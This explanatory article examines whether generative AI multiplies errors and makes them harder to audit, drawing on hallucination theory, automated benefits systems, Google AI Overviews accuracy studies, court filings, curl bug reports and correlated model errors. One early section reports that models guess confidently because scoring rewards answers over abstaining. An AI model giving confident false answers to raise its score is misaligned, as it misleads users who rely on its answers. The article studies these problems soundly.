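# Does generative AI multiply errors and make them harder to audit?

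## What do "amplifying errors" and "harder to audit" mean?

Generative AI systems produce new text, code, images or speech on request. Most run on large language models, which are programs fitted to very large collections of writing. People use these systems to draft medical notes, letters, reports and software, and some of the output is wrong. Critics make two separate complaints about this. The first is that output is so easy to produce that a flaw which would once have spoiled a handful of documents can end up in millions. The second is that outsiders have a harder time finding errors, or learning where one came from, than they would with older software or a human employee. Both complaints are older than generative AI, and "amplify" and "audit" each have several meanings.

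### How a language model can be fluent and wrong

A language model writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it to the text. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* describes two stages of training. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a huge body of existing text. In fine-tuning, they adjust it to follow instructions, typically with the help of human ratings. The basic procedure generates a plausible continuation rather than retrieving a verified fact. That continuation is very often true, which is why the systems are useful, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

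The usual name for a fluent statement that is false, or has no basis in its sources, is a hallucination. It is tempting to blame errors in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that this cannot be the whole explanation. Their argument compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can double as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that sorts badly must then also write badly, and the theorem gives the exchange rate:

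error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. The last two terms are often small. A model can tell correct spellings from incorrect ones well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and if the right one is missing from the training text, the model can't infer it. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those appear many times in training.

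This result applies to a model fresh from pretraining, and later stages of training reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that some hallucination remains because of how developers score their models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini had an error rate above three quarters and GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer, made far fewer errors. Human ratings also encourage guessing, since raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some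 questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain.

### The argument before generative AI

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Keats Citron examined the software that American agencies use to decide who gets public benefits. Programmers had changed the rules in laws and regulations when they translated them into code. Her main case is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which went live in September 2004. By April 2007 programmers had put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that appeared in no law. Another denied it to pregnant women.

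The system issued hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. Colorado's error rate for food stamps was about 2.93% before the launch and 7.42% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.48%. Caseworkers reviewed and finalized the decisions. Citron attributes their failure to stop the errors to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite other evidence that should make them doubt it.

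She also complained that nobody could tell what had gone wrong in a given case. In her example, a sixty-year-old woman loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the street. The software does not class her as homeless, which lowers her food stamps. The caseworker may have misread the facts about the sister, a programmer may have wrongly excluded anyone who stays with relatives, or the result may have depended on whether the caseworker had ticked "beggar", a question that neither federal nor state policy required. The woman cannot find out which. Well-known successors to Colorado's system include Australia's Robodebt scheme of automated welfare debts.

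In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) applied the argument to software that scores people, and argued that regulators should be able to test such systems for fairness and accuracy. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2016) brought the argument to a general audience in *Weapons of Math Destruction*, using the title phrase for models that combine opacity, scale and damage. The Los Angeles Times (2016) described these traits as scale, secrecy and the capacity to do harm.

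Her opening case is Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher in Washington whose principal and pupils' parents thought highly of her. Half of Wysocki's evaluation was a score that an algorithm computed from her pupils' test results, and in 2011 the district fired her along with 205 others. Wysocki suspected that someone at her pupils' previous schools had corrected their answer sheets, which would have made ordinary results in her class look like a decline. Officials called the evidence suggestive but not conclusive, and the firing stood.

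O'Neil adds to Citron an explanation of why such errors last. If an online shop recommends lawn-care books to teenage girls, clicks drop and engineers adjust the program. A school district that fires a good teacher gets no similar signal that it made a mistake. Opacity makes the problem worse because the person with the best reason to complain cannot see what went wrong.

Generative systems differ from these earlier systems in what they produce, where people use them and how much each output costs. Colorado's software produced a decision and an amount, which an inspector could compare with the statute, whereas a language model produces open-ended prose. One invented sentence may sit among thirty true ones, and there is no faulty line of code for a programmer to correct. Much of the use also happens outside any institution's procedures. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) reported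 that one in ten doctors already used ChatGPT in daily work and that patients were using it to diagnose themselves. No agency bought the software for those patients, and nobody reviews what it tells them. O'Neil's models were cheap per person, but somebody had to commission each one, as the Washington schools did when they hired a consultancy. A language model's user only has to type a sentence, and each additional output costs close to nothing, so the budget no longer limits the number of outputs.

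### What it means to amplify an error

The plainest meaning of "amplifying errors" is producing more errors in total. An office that used to send a thousand letters a month and now sends a hundred thousand may well send more faulty ones, even if the average letter has improved.

Amplification can also mean repeating the same error in many places, whether or not the total number of errors rises. Human caseworkers make scattered mistakes, while Colorado's cancer rule made the same mistake for every patient it affected. Language models may repeat an error less exactly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Every copy of that model has the same gap in its knowledge, but the gap can produce different false statements,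 which makes it harder to spot by comparing documents.

"Amplifying errors" can also mean carrying them into later work. Fortune (2025) reported that an AI tool called Annie introduced factual errors about a patient at a British medical practice. The rules for such tools require a clinician to review the output before it enters the record, yet the errors went in. Anyone who later relies on that record also relies on its errors, and some critics fear that whole archives could become contaminated this way. The OECD describes a similar "vicious cycle" in which synthetic content of uneven quality spreads online and developers train new models on it.

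A simple product keeps track of the total:

uncaught errors = volume × error rate × share that escapes checks

Volume is the number of outputs in a period. The error rate is the share of outputs that contain an error, by some stated definition of error. An uncaught error is one that passes every check and reaches someone who relies on it. For example, if a hypothetical clinic produces 10,000 notes a year, 5% of them contain errors, and reviewers miss 40% of the faulty notes, the clinic passes on 200 faulty notes a year. That number would stay at 200 after a tenfold rise in volume only if the error rate multiplied by the share of faulty notes that reviewers miss fell to a tenth of its earlier value.

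The three factors are not independent. Reviewers with ten times as much to read may read less carefully, so growth in volume can also raise the share of errors that escape review. Multiplying the factors also counts 200 copies of one mistake the same as 200 unrelated mistakes, and it leaves out how an uncaught error spreads when someone uses it as input for other work.

The number of errors also doesn't measure harm, which depends on how serious each error is and how long it goes uncorrected. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. A Denver newspaper wrote about the cancer patients' trouble with Colorado's system in May 2005, but programmers didn't fix the rule until March 2007, so a known error kept producing new cases for almost two years.

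### What an auditor can examine

In an audit, someone other than the maker or user checks whether a system or its outputs meet a stated standard. The auditor may examine a sample of outputs, the record of one case, or the model itself, and each requires a different kind of access.

To audit a sample of outputs, an auditor needs the documents and some independent knowledge of what they should contain. Ontario's auditor general used this approach to audit AI scribes, programs that turn a medical consultation into a written note. According to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), the office reviewed tests on two simulated consultations and found that the province's recommended scribes regularly produced incorrect, incomplete and hallucinated information. A simulation helps because the auditor can know exactly what the doctor and patient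 said, and can check the notes against it without examining the model. Two consultations are enough to show that the errors occur, but they are a weak basis for estimating how often they would occur across a province's clinics.

An audit trail records who produced what in a single case, from which inputs, with which model version, and what somebody changed afterwards. The woman in Citron's illustration had no such record. The designers of the Colorado system and a similar one in Texas could have built one in but chose not to. Generative AI produces plenty of raw material for an audit trail. Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News* lists transcripts, prompts, confidence scores and alternate recommendations that accumulate as a medical note is produced, and hospitals have to decide which of these belong in the legal record.

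If an institution discards its logs of a model's inputs and outputs, running the model again may not reproduce them. The same question can produce incompatible answers in separate runs, as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes. This kind of audit therefore depends on institutions keeping logs and letting an outsider read them. Even a complete log doesn't show why an input led to a particular output.

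Auditors can examine the model itself by asking it test questions. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on the names of 200 species that do not exist, with a prompt that allowed "NA" as an answer. About a third of the 11,399 responses assigned the imaginary microbe to a category anyway. The rate ranged from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst. Such a test requires permission to run the model many times and assurance that it is the version people use. Examining the model's internal numbers or training data requires the developer's cooperation, unless the developer has published them.

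An auditor may have one of these kinds of access without another. For example, a company may let anyone question its model but keep no record of what the model wrote for a particular customer. An auditor could then measure how often the model gets a set of test questions wrong, but not reconstruct an answer that misled a customer.

### The two claims and the replies to them

Critics who say generative AI amplifies errors mean that, by making content easier to produce, it increases the number of errors people rely on, repeats the same errors across many users, and feeds them into later work. Critics who say it makes errors harder to audit mean that its errors are harder to find and trace than those of people or conventional software, because its output has no fixed form, its process can't be read like a set of rules, and the records are often missing.

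One reply is that people check the output. KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026), an opinion piece for health-care leaders, argues that no clinical recommendation from an AI should carry authority without "explicit, documented human attestation". It calls for clear labels on AI-generated content, defined expectations for the clinician's review, and audit trails that show the clinician engaged with the text. This reply concerns the share of errors that escapes checks in the formula. It also addresses the audit claim, since a named person has signed off on the output.

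Others argue that AI's error rate should be compared with that of the people and procedures it replaces, measured on the same task. Supporters of government automation were already saying in Citron's time that software interprets a rule the same way in every case. O'Neil similarly grants that the computerized risk scores judges consult in sentencing are an improvement "by many measures", more consistent and less subject to a judge's moods. She still objects that they may hide bias instead of removing it.

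Defenders answer the audit claim by saying that a model can be tested in ways a caseworker can't. Testers can ask it the same question ten thousand times with one detail changed, or try it on imaginary applicants before it handles real ones. Defenders add that a repair to a model reaches all its users at once, whereas one employee's lesson isn't passed on to the others. Citron made much the same point about benefits software, arguing that once experts have corrected a fault, every later case benefits at almost no extra cost. But she was writing about coded rules, where a programmer can find the faulty rule and replace it.

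## Can total errors rise while each answer becomes more accurate?

Yes, if the number of answers grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. Suppose a system produces V₁ outputs in one period with an error rate of e₁, and V₂ outputs in a later period with a lower error rate of e₂. If the share of errors that escape checks stays the same, total uncaught errors rise when

V₂ / V₁ > e₁ / e₂

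A startup called Oumi twice tested Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. It found 15% of the answers wrong in October 2025 and 9% wrong in February 2026. Despite that improvement, the total number of wrong answers would rise if the number of overviews grew by more than two thirds. A hundred million overviews at the old rate would contain 15 million wrong answers, and so would about 167 million at the new rate.

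User numbers give a rough idea of whether volume grew that much. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, cites Google's figure of 2 billion monthly users in July 2025. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an October study of overviews on medical questions, gives 2.5 billion. That is 25% more users in about fifteen months. For total errors to return to their old level, each user would also have to see a third more overviews, so the total may well have fallen over the four months between Oumi's tests.

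The number of AI Overviews Google shows has almost certainly risen since the feature launched in 2024. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) notes that Google expanded the feature from seven countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025 and showed it on a growing share of searches.

### How Oumi tested the overviews

Oumi ran its tests at the request of The New York Times, which published the results in April 2026. Oumi entered SimpleQA's 4,326 questions into Google and retried when no overview appeared. Its software took a screenshot of each overview, turned the image into text and collected the passages the overview cited. One language model then compared the overview with SimpleQA's answer key. Another, built by Oumi, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim.

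People checked some of these judgments by hand. On 25 accurate overviews, Oumi reports no false positives from its own model and about 3% false negatives. The sample is small, but judging errors would have to be far more common to produce the differences Oumi found.

Google's system was 85% accurate in October, when it ran on Gemini 2, and 91% accurate in February, when it ran on Gemini 3. Its error rate fell from 15% to 9%, a drop of two fifths.

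Oumi also counted fully supported answers, meaning those whose cited sources back every claim in them, and found that they were rarer in February than in October. According to the Times article, which also ran as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, 37% of correct answers lacked full support in October and 56% did in February. Combined with the accuracy rates, those figures imply that about 54% of overviews were both correct and fully supported in October, and about 40% in February (Oumi's own figure is 39%). Users in February were more likely than those in October to get the right answer, but less likely to be able to confirm it from the links.

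For example, Google's AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on May 11, 1986. Readers could not have settled the date from the three sources it cited, because a Facebook post gave no opening date, a travel blog was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page gave both years.

Weaker support from the linked pages doesn't add wrong answers, but it could raise the share of them that checks miss. The effect on ordinary users is probably small, because few of them follow the links. Chandler cites Pew Research Center research in which people who saw an overview clicked a link inside it in only 1% of cases. Weaker support matters more to people who want to check the answers, including auditors.

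Oumi checked only whether each overview answered the question correctly. An overview that gave the right date but added a false detail about the building would count as correct, so the share of overviews containing something false may have been higher than 9%.

### Where 57 million errors an hour comes from

The widely repeated totals are all based on Google's 5 trillion searches a year. TechSpot reported more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour, which is 10% of 5 trillion, or 500 billion, divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. This assumes every search produced an overview. Chandler assumes that half of searches do and uses the 9% error rate, which gives 225 billion wrong answers a year, or about 26 million an hour. Almost all of the gap between the two totals comes from the assumed share of searches with an overview.

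Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, Xu and colleagues measured that share by sending Google 55,393 queries that were trending in the United States, and 13.7% of them returned an overview. Using that figure in the same calculation lowers the total to about 7 million an hour.

| Source of the assumed share | Searches with an overview | Error rate | Wrong answers a year | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
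| TechSpot | 100% | 10% | 500 billion | 57 million |
| Chandler | 50% | 9% | 225 billion | 26 million |
| Xu and colleagues | 13.7% | 9% | 62 billion | 7 million |

The 13.7% may not hold for all Google searches either, because more than half of the trending queries concerned sports. The share also depends heavily on how people phrase a search. Google showed an overview for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. The table is therefore best read as a range. Every row also uses an error rate from SimpleQA, and Google disputes that SimpleQA is a fair test.

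### Are the test questions like real searches?

A Google spokesperson, Ned Adriance, told the Times that the study had "serious holes". Google said that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Google has its own fact-checked version of SimpleQA, which keeps about a quarter of the questions, and that each Gemini model's scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points.

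Oumi's reply partly answers the complaint about incorrect information. Three percentage points is small compared with 91% accuracy, but it would be a third of a 9% error rate. The reply doesn't address the complaint about real searches, because the fact-checked questions come from the same set.

That complaint has some force. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA's makers selected questions that at least one AI model had got wrong. Those questions are harder than a typical search for a pharmacy's opening hours, so the selection pushes the measured error rate up. On the other hand, SimpleQA questions have short, settled answers, and many real searches don't. The Times describes a man in Toronto who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview said there were no credible reports of the death, directly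 above a newspaper headline about it. SimpleQA does little to measure how often Google gets recent news wrong.

Xu and colleagues used real queries and measured whether the cited pages supported each claim, not whether the claim was true. They split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each one with the full text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89% of the claims and contradicted 2.7%. Another 7.0% appeared in none of the cited pages, and the pages conflicted with one another on the remaining 1.4%. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's judgments and agreed with 98.

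Oumi had found support for only 67% of claims. Part of the difference is probably because Oumi compared each claim with the passages Google had linked to, while Xu and colleagues used whole pages. Their estimate that 11% of claims were unsupported may still be too high, because they couldn't read sources on social media and video sites, and weather pages had often changed by the time they copied them. If the unread social and video pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5%.

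The two studies' results are closer when they are measured by whole overviews. Xu and colleagues found that 42% of overviews were fully supported. Overviews in their sample averaged about thirteen claims, so even a low rate of unsupported claims leaves most overviews with at least one.

### What would users have found without the overview?

An overview can be wrong 9% of the time and still reduce the number of people who end up misinformed. What matters is the difference between its error rate and that of whatever the user would otherwise have relied on:

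net change in errors = overviews shown × (overview error rate − error rate of what users would have relied on instead)

If people reading the ordinary results would have reached a wrong answer 12% of the time, overviews with a 9% error rate would reduce errors, even while producing billions of wrong answers a year. The Decoder notes that Oumi's study doesn't address this comparison. The other studies of overviews offer some clues but don't measure it either.

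Overviews seem to replace reading. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%, with no gain in users' reported satisfaction. They also scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1, using expert and public ratings. The sites that overviews cited averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for everything on the first page of results. But the top result alone averaged 0.78, slightly better than the overview's sources for the same searches (0.74). Relying on overviews may therefore have slightly lowered the quality of sources for people who used to click only the first link, while raising it for those who used to read down the page.

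Google also has an older feature, Featured Snippets, which shows a passage from a web page near the top of the results. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. It found medical safeguards in 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets. Both figures are poor, but overviews did no worse than snippets. None of this supports counting all 7 million, or 57 million, hourly errors as additional to those people would have met anyway.

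### Does cheaper writing lead to more of it?

People would have made most of those Google searches without AI. The critics' argument is stronger where AI leads people to write things that would not otherwise exist, because the new errors don't replace old ones. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) recounts an early sign of this. In February 2023, the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld received five times its usual number of submissions and temporarily stopped accepting them.

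Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect among scientists. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. They built a detector by comparing abstracts from before 2023 with versions rewritten by a language model. They treated an author's first flagged paper as the point when that author adopted AI, then compared adopters' output with that of similar researchers who hadn't adopted it.

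Adopters' output rose by 36.2% in the mathematics, physics and computing archive, 52.9% in the biology archive, and 59.8% in the archive for social science, law and the humanities. By the break-even rule, errors per paper would have to fall by 27% to 37% to keep adopters' total errors level.

The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. Adoption wasn't random, and their method dates adoption from a paper the author has already produced. A scientist having a productive year posts more abstracts, which gives the detector more chances to flag one, so higher output could explain some of the measured adoption instead of resulting from it.

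The study didn't count factual errors, but its results suggest why reviewers might miss more of them. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers with no sign of AI use, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Editors who used polished, complex prose as a rough sign of careful work can no longer do so, and they have more papers to read.

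Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, are less alarmed. They studied 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Growth in the number of papers sped up after 2022 in computer science and physics. In mathematics, growth was marginal outside Asia, and a jump in health and life sciences looked more like recovery from the pandemic. They found little sign of a broad decline in the writing. Vocabulary stayed as varied as before, and technical terms became more common. But these measures would barely detect false results or invented citations, so they are weak evidence about the error rate.

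### Lawsuits without lawyers

Federal courts in the United States keep better counts. Shah and Levy found that from fiscal 2005 to 2022, an average of 23,210 new civil cases a year, excluding prisoners' petitions, involved people representing themselves. In fiscal 2025 the number was 79% higher, at 41,490. Their share of all such cases rose from about 11% to 16.8%, while the number of cases with lawyers on both sides stayed roughly flat.

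The growth came mostly in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where drafting a complaint is a large part of the work. It was almost absent in patent and securities cases. Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints and found AI-generated text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

Self-represented cases also averaged more entries in the court's log. An entry can be a motion, a response or a judge's order, and somebody at the court has to deal with it. By the second quarter of 2025, these cases averaged 23.3 entries in their first 180 days, 38% more than the 16.9 before AI. Because there were also more such cases, the total number of these entries per court rose by 158%.

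*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that quarterly filings by self-represented plaintiffs rose 54.7% after ChatGPT's release. Complaints with signs of AI drafting contained more citations than the others, but courts dismissed them more often (61.1% against 53.6%), and the plaintiffs who filed them were no more likely to win. The dismissal rate doesn't measure errors, however. AI may be adding mistakes to sound claims, or helping people bring weak claims they would once have dropped.

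Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told MLex (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*) that Shah and Levy's research doesn't prove that AI caused the extra filings. He said the same is largely true of similar analyses. Consumer debt and defaults have also risen, and self-represented filings grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the time of the Great Recession.

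Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, come closer to testing the cause. They used petitions from prisoners, who generally have much less access to chatbots, as a comparison group. Across 89 court districts, self-representation outside prison rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions by fiscal 2025, or 5.7 points after an adjustment for earlier trends. The comparison helps to rule out changes that affected everyone who files in a district, but not Tashea's explanation, since debt could push people outside prison into court without affecting prisoners. Still, AI is probably responsible for a good part of the recent rise, because it is several times larger than the rise around the recession and debt does little to explain the increase in civil rights suits.

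### Bug reports that got better

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay rewards for reports of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. During 2025, people began sending them large numbers of reports written by chatbots. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, described the problem in a talk, *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. The reports contained imaginary vulnerabilities and made-up function names, and their length made each one slow to refute.

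In January 2026 curl's bug bounty program received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs but none described a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* (2026). According to LWN, Stenberg had already tried making reporters declare AI use, banning them and shaming them in public. The project then stopped paying rewards.

By April, most of the junk reports had stopped, but the volume remained high. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double that of earlier years. Almost all of them involved AI, and 15% to 16% identified genuine vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. Because the confirmation rate was back at its old level and volume had more than quadrupled, the maintainers were getting over four times as many genuine vulnerabilities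 and over four times as many reports that didn't identify one. Ending the rewards may have driven off careless reporters, and the tools had also improved, but Stenberg's figures can't separate the two effects. In an informal poll, people from other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend.

By November 2026, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. That month, a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent it 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed five, as Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

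The error rate of that batch was 89% if an error means wrongly calling something a vulnerability, and 9% if it means reporting a problem where there was none. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but thought they too often called bugs vulnerabilities, and curl had recently tightened its own criteria for what qualifies. The maintainers had to assess all 45 reports either way, and eleven of the bugs still needed attention when Stenberg wrote. Since October 26, the maintainers have asked people to post less serious reports in public, partly so that outsiders can help assess them.

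## Do different AI systems make the same mistakes?

Language models from different companies pick the same wrong answer much more often than they would by chance, at least on multiple-choice tests. The formula for uncaught errors doesn't account for this overlap. Researchers disagree about why the errors coincide and what to compare them with.

### Why shared errors matter

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. Suitable applicants get one wrong rejection each on average, whether or not the employers make the same mistakes. If the employers err independently, the chance that all ten reject a given suitable applicant is one in ten billion. If they all use one program that repeats its mistakes exactly, one in ten suitable applicants is rejected by all ten employers, and the rest by none.

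If every hospital in a region uses a note-taking program with the same fault, the same errors will appear in all their records at the same time, so one hospital's records can't be used to check another's. But people may notice a fault sooner when it appears everywhere.

A second opinion is also worth less when errors are shared. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

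both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent and rises as the models make the same errors more often. In the paper's example, one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, only 0.5% of false claims are accepted by both. If the better model errs only where the worse one does, that share is 5%, and asking the worse model never exposes a mistake by the better one. If the correlation is 0.3, the share is about 2.5%, so comparing the two answers would miss about half of the better model's mistakes.

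### The same wrong option

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. It measured agreement only on questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because accurate models often agree just by both being right. On the Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, pairs chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

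Models agreed on errors more often when they shared a developer or an underlying architecture. They also agreed more often when they were more accurate. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy went with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement on errors, compared with about two points for a shared developer. Better models therefore make fewer mistakes, but another good model is more likely to repeat those mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

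Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. On average, 87% of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option. Any question that only one model missed would count as 100% agreement and raise this average.

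The researchers also combined the fifteen models' answers by majority vote. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Voting would still help someone who didn't know which model to trust, since it beat eleven of the fifteen models and was nearly ten points better than their average score of 74.6%. The researchers' conclusion that majority voting does not help is therefore slightly overstated. But if the models had the same scores and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

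At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence that the group "knows" the answers. If fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues, however, take the figure to mean that the group "knows" the answer but voting can't recover it.

Some of the shared failures came from the test itself. Two of the ten hardest questions concerned a government resolution that the models had not received. Another depended on a court ruling issued after the models were trained. A tax question had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Models also tended to miss questions whose correct answer was "both" or "none of the above", because they picked a specific, plausible option instead.

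Multiple-choice tests probably make errors look more alike than they would in ordinary writing. DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays, for example, didn't match one another. But models also share errors when they answer freely. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of about 0.59 between the errors of different models, and 0.91 between repeated answers from the same model. Mistakes in the answer key could produce this pattern, but only 5.5% of the questions looked suspect, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by about 5%.

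### How many opinions are three models worth?

Averaging several estimates helps because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If k sources have errors of equal variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of n independent sources has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of effectively independent opinions:

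n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The idea is older than language models. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured the correlation (r) between the forecasting errors of three developers' models. Spiro took 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each give a probability of yes. The error was that probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. The models might have seen some outcomes in training, but the average was 0.78 after Spiro removed the 154 questions where this seemed likely.

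For three models with r = 0.77, the formula gives

n = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 3 / 2.54 ≈ 1.2

Someone who consults all three therefore gets little more than one independent opinion. Adding more models of the same kind would barely help, because n cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.3 here.

The formula leaves out any bias that affects every answer equally. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave an overestimate of about 11 points, whatever the value of r.

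The correlation of 0.77 also overstates how similar the models' judgments are, because all forecasters' errors are measured against the same outcomes. If two people each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors match on every toss, even though neither misjudged the odds. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research. A fair comparison would have people and models answer the same questions.

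Asking one model the same question repeatedly also yields fewer independent votes than attempts. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) examined majority voting on competition mathematics, where a model tends to repeat its systematic mistakes. With a correlation of 0.3 between attempts, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent votes. The paper found that having each attempt use a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, didn't deliver the expected benefit.

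### Did the models' bias reach human forecasters?

If people adopt the models' forecasts, people's errors could become as closely linked as the models' own. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before that month with its first after February 1, 2023.

The community's forecasts had moved slightly toward the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20), but they had also moved toward the true outcome, as forecasts should when news comes in. After Spiro adjusted for that, the remaining movement toward the models was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

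This is weak evidence that people resist the models' influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It covered the first few months after ChatGPT's launch, and it used forecasts from much later models to stand in for whatever people consulted at the time. Metaculus forecasters were also more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. A person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may well behave differently.

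### Four million job applications

The best evidence from real decisions is about hiring software that was not generative. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, which sold screening software to 156 employers in the dataset. Between 2018 and 2022, 3.4 million applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, a statistical model compared an applicant's play with that of current employees and either recommended the applicant or didn't. Employers typically rejected applicants it didn't recommend.

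Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, compared with 4% among those who applied to ten. On average, the software declined to recommend 42% of applications. If that rate applied independently to every application, about 3% of people would be rejected for all four positions and about 0.02% for all ten. This comparison is rough because some positions are more selective than others. Using the actual rate for each position, the researchers also found far more people rejected for every position they applied to than independent decisions would produce.

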